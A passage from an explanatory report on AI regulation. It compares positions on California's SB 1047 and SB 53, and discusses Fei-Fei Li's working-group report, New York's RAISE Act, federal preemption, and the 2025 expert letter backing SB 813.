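| Open-weight models | Wants policy to encourage them | Describes benefits and risks; proposes no exemption | Same duties as closed models | Same duties as closed models, but much lighter ones |
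| Public computing | Wants much more public investment | Outside the report's scope | Unfunded plan for CalCompute | Nearly the same plan, to take effect only if funded |
| Disclosure | Not part of her argument | Central recommendation | Redacted safety protocol and audit report; incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework and a report on each model; incidents within 15 days |

Li's support for the report is compatible with her op-ed, because the report doesn't recommend the liability and shutdown rules she had opposed. Its recommendations on what governments should require go further than the op-ed, but the report has 22 other authors, so it is weaker evidence of her personal views than an article she signed alone.

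The same caution applies to her joint statement with Cuéllar and Chayes on SB 53. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, they said the law "moves us towards" their principles of transparency and "trust but verify". They approved of the law but did not say it goes far enough, and they did not mention that legislators had removed the audits, which would have provided much of the verification.

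Ng's company, DeepLearning.AI, covered the report in a newsletter article, *California Reframes AI Regulations*, which describes the group's principles as an attempt to balance innovation with careful governance. The article is not a statement by Ng, so it doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about regulating models.

### New York and federal preemption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began closer to SB 1047. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly committee. The maximum for a first violation was $1 million by the time the state opened registration for developers in late 2026, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter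 deadline than SB 53's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Some technology companies had argued that AI laws should come from the federal government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom instead called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. The California Governor's Office (2025) had raised the same issue when the working group's report appeared, contrasting the report with a bill of President Trump's that it said would gut state protections against AI-generated abuse.

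The report Li co-led takes a moderate position on federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones. It warns that different rules in every state would burden developers, and it leaves room for federal action that protects people about as well as state rules would. But it also cites tobacco as a cautionary case, in which weak federal rules blocked states that wanted to do more. SB 53 takes a similar approach. It yields where federal law overrides it, and it lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard at least as strict.

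### The SB 813 letter

In April 2025, 21 scholars and other experts endorsed SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, in a letter published by Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that co-sponsored it. Unlike SB 1047, which would have added legal risk for developers, SB 813 would have reduced it for those who volunteered to have their AI certified by private bodies approved by the attorney general. In return for certification, they would have received immunity from civil lawsuits over harm their AI caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

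Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that some signatories had actively opposed SB 1047 or stayed out of the debate. The only former opponent it named in its opening paragraphs was Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The letter is better evidence that supporters of SB 1047 had become willing to accept a voluntary system, since Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell, who had called the bill the "bare minimum" in 2024, all signed it.

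Li, Ng and LeCun did not sign, and neither did any of the five University of California professors who had signed the *Open Letter* asking for a veto. Some of the less prominent academics behind the August researchers' statement might have signed, but no list of their names is readily available to compare.

McNerney's office later announced a revised SB 813 that would work alongside AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on independent AI auditors. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had reviewed both SB 1047 and SB 53, said that good AI policy "requires independent verification of safety".
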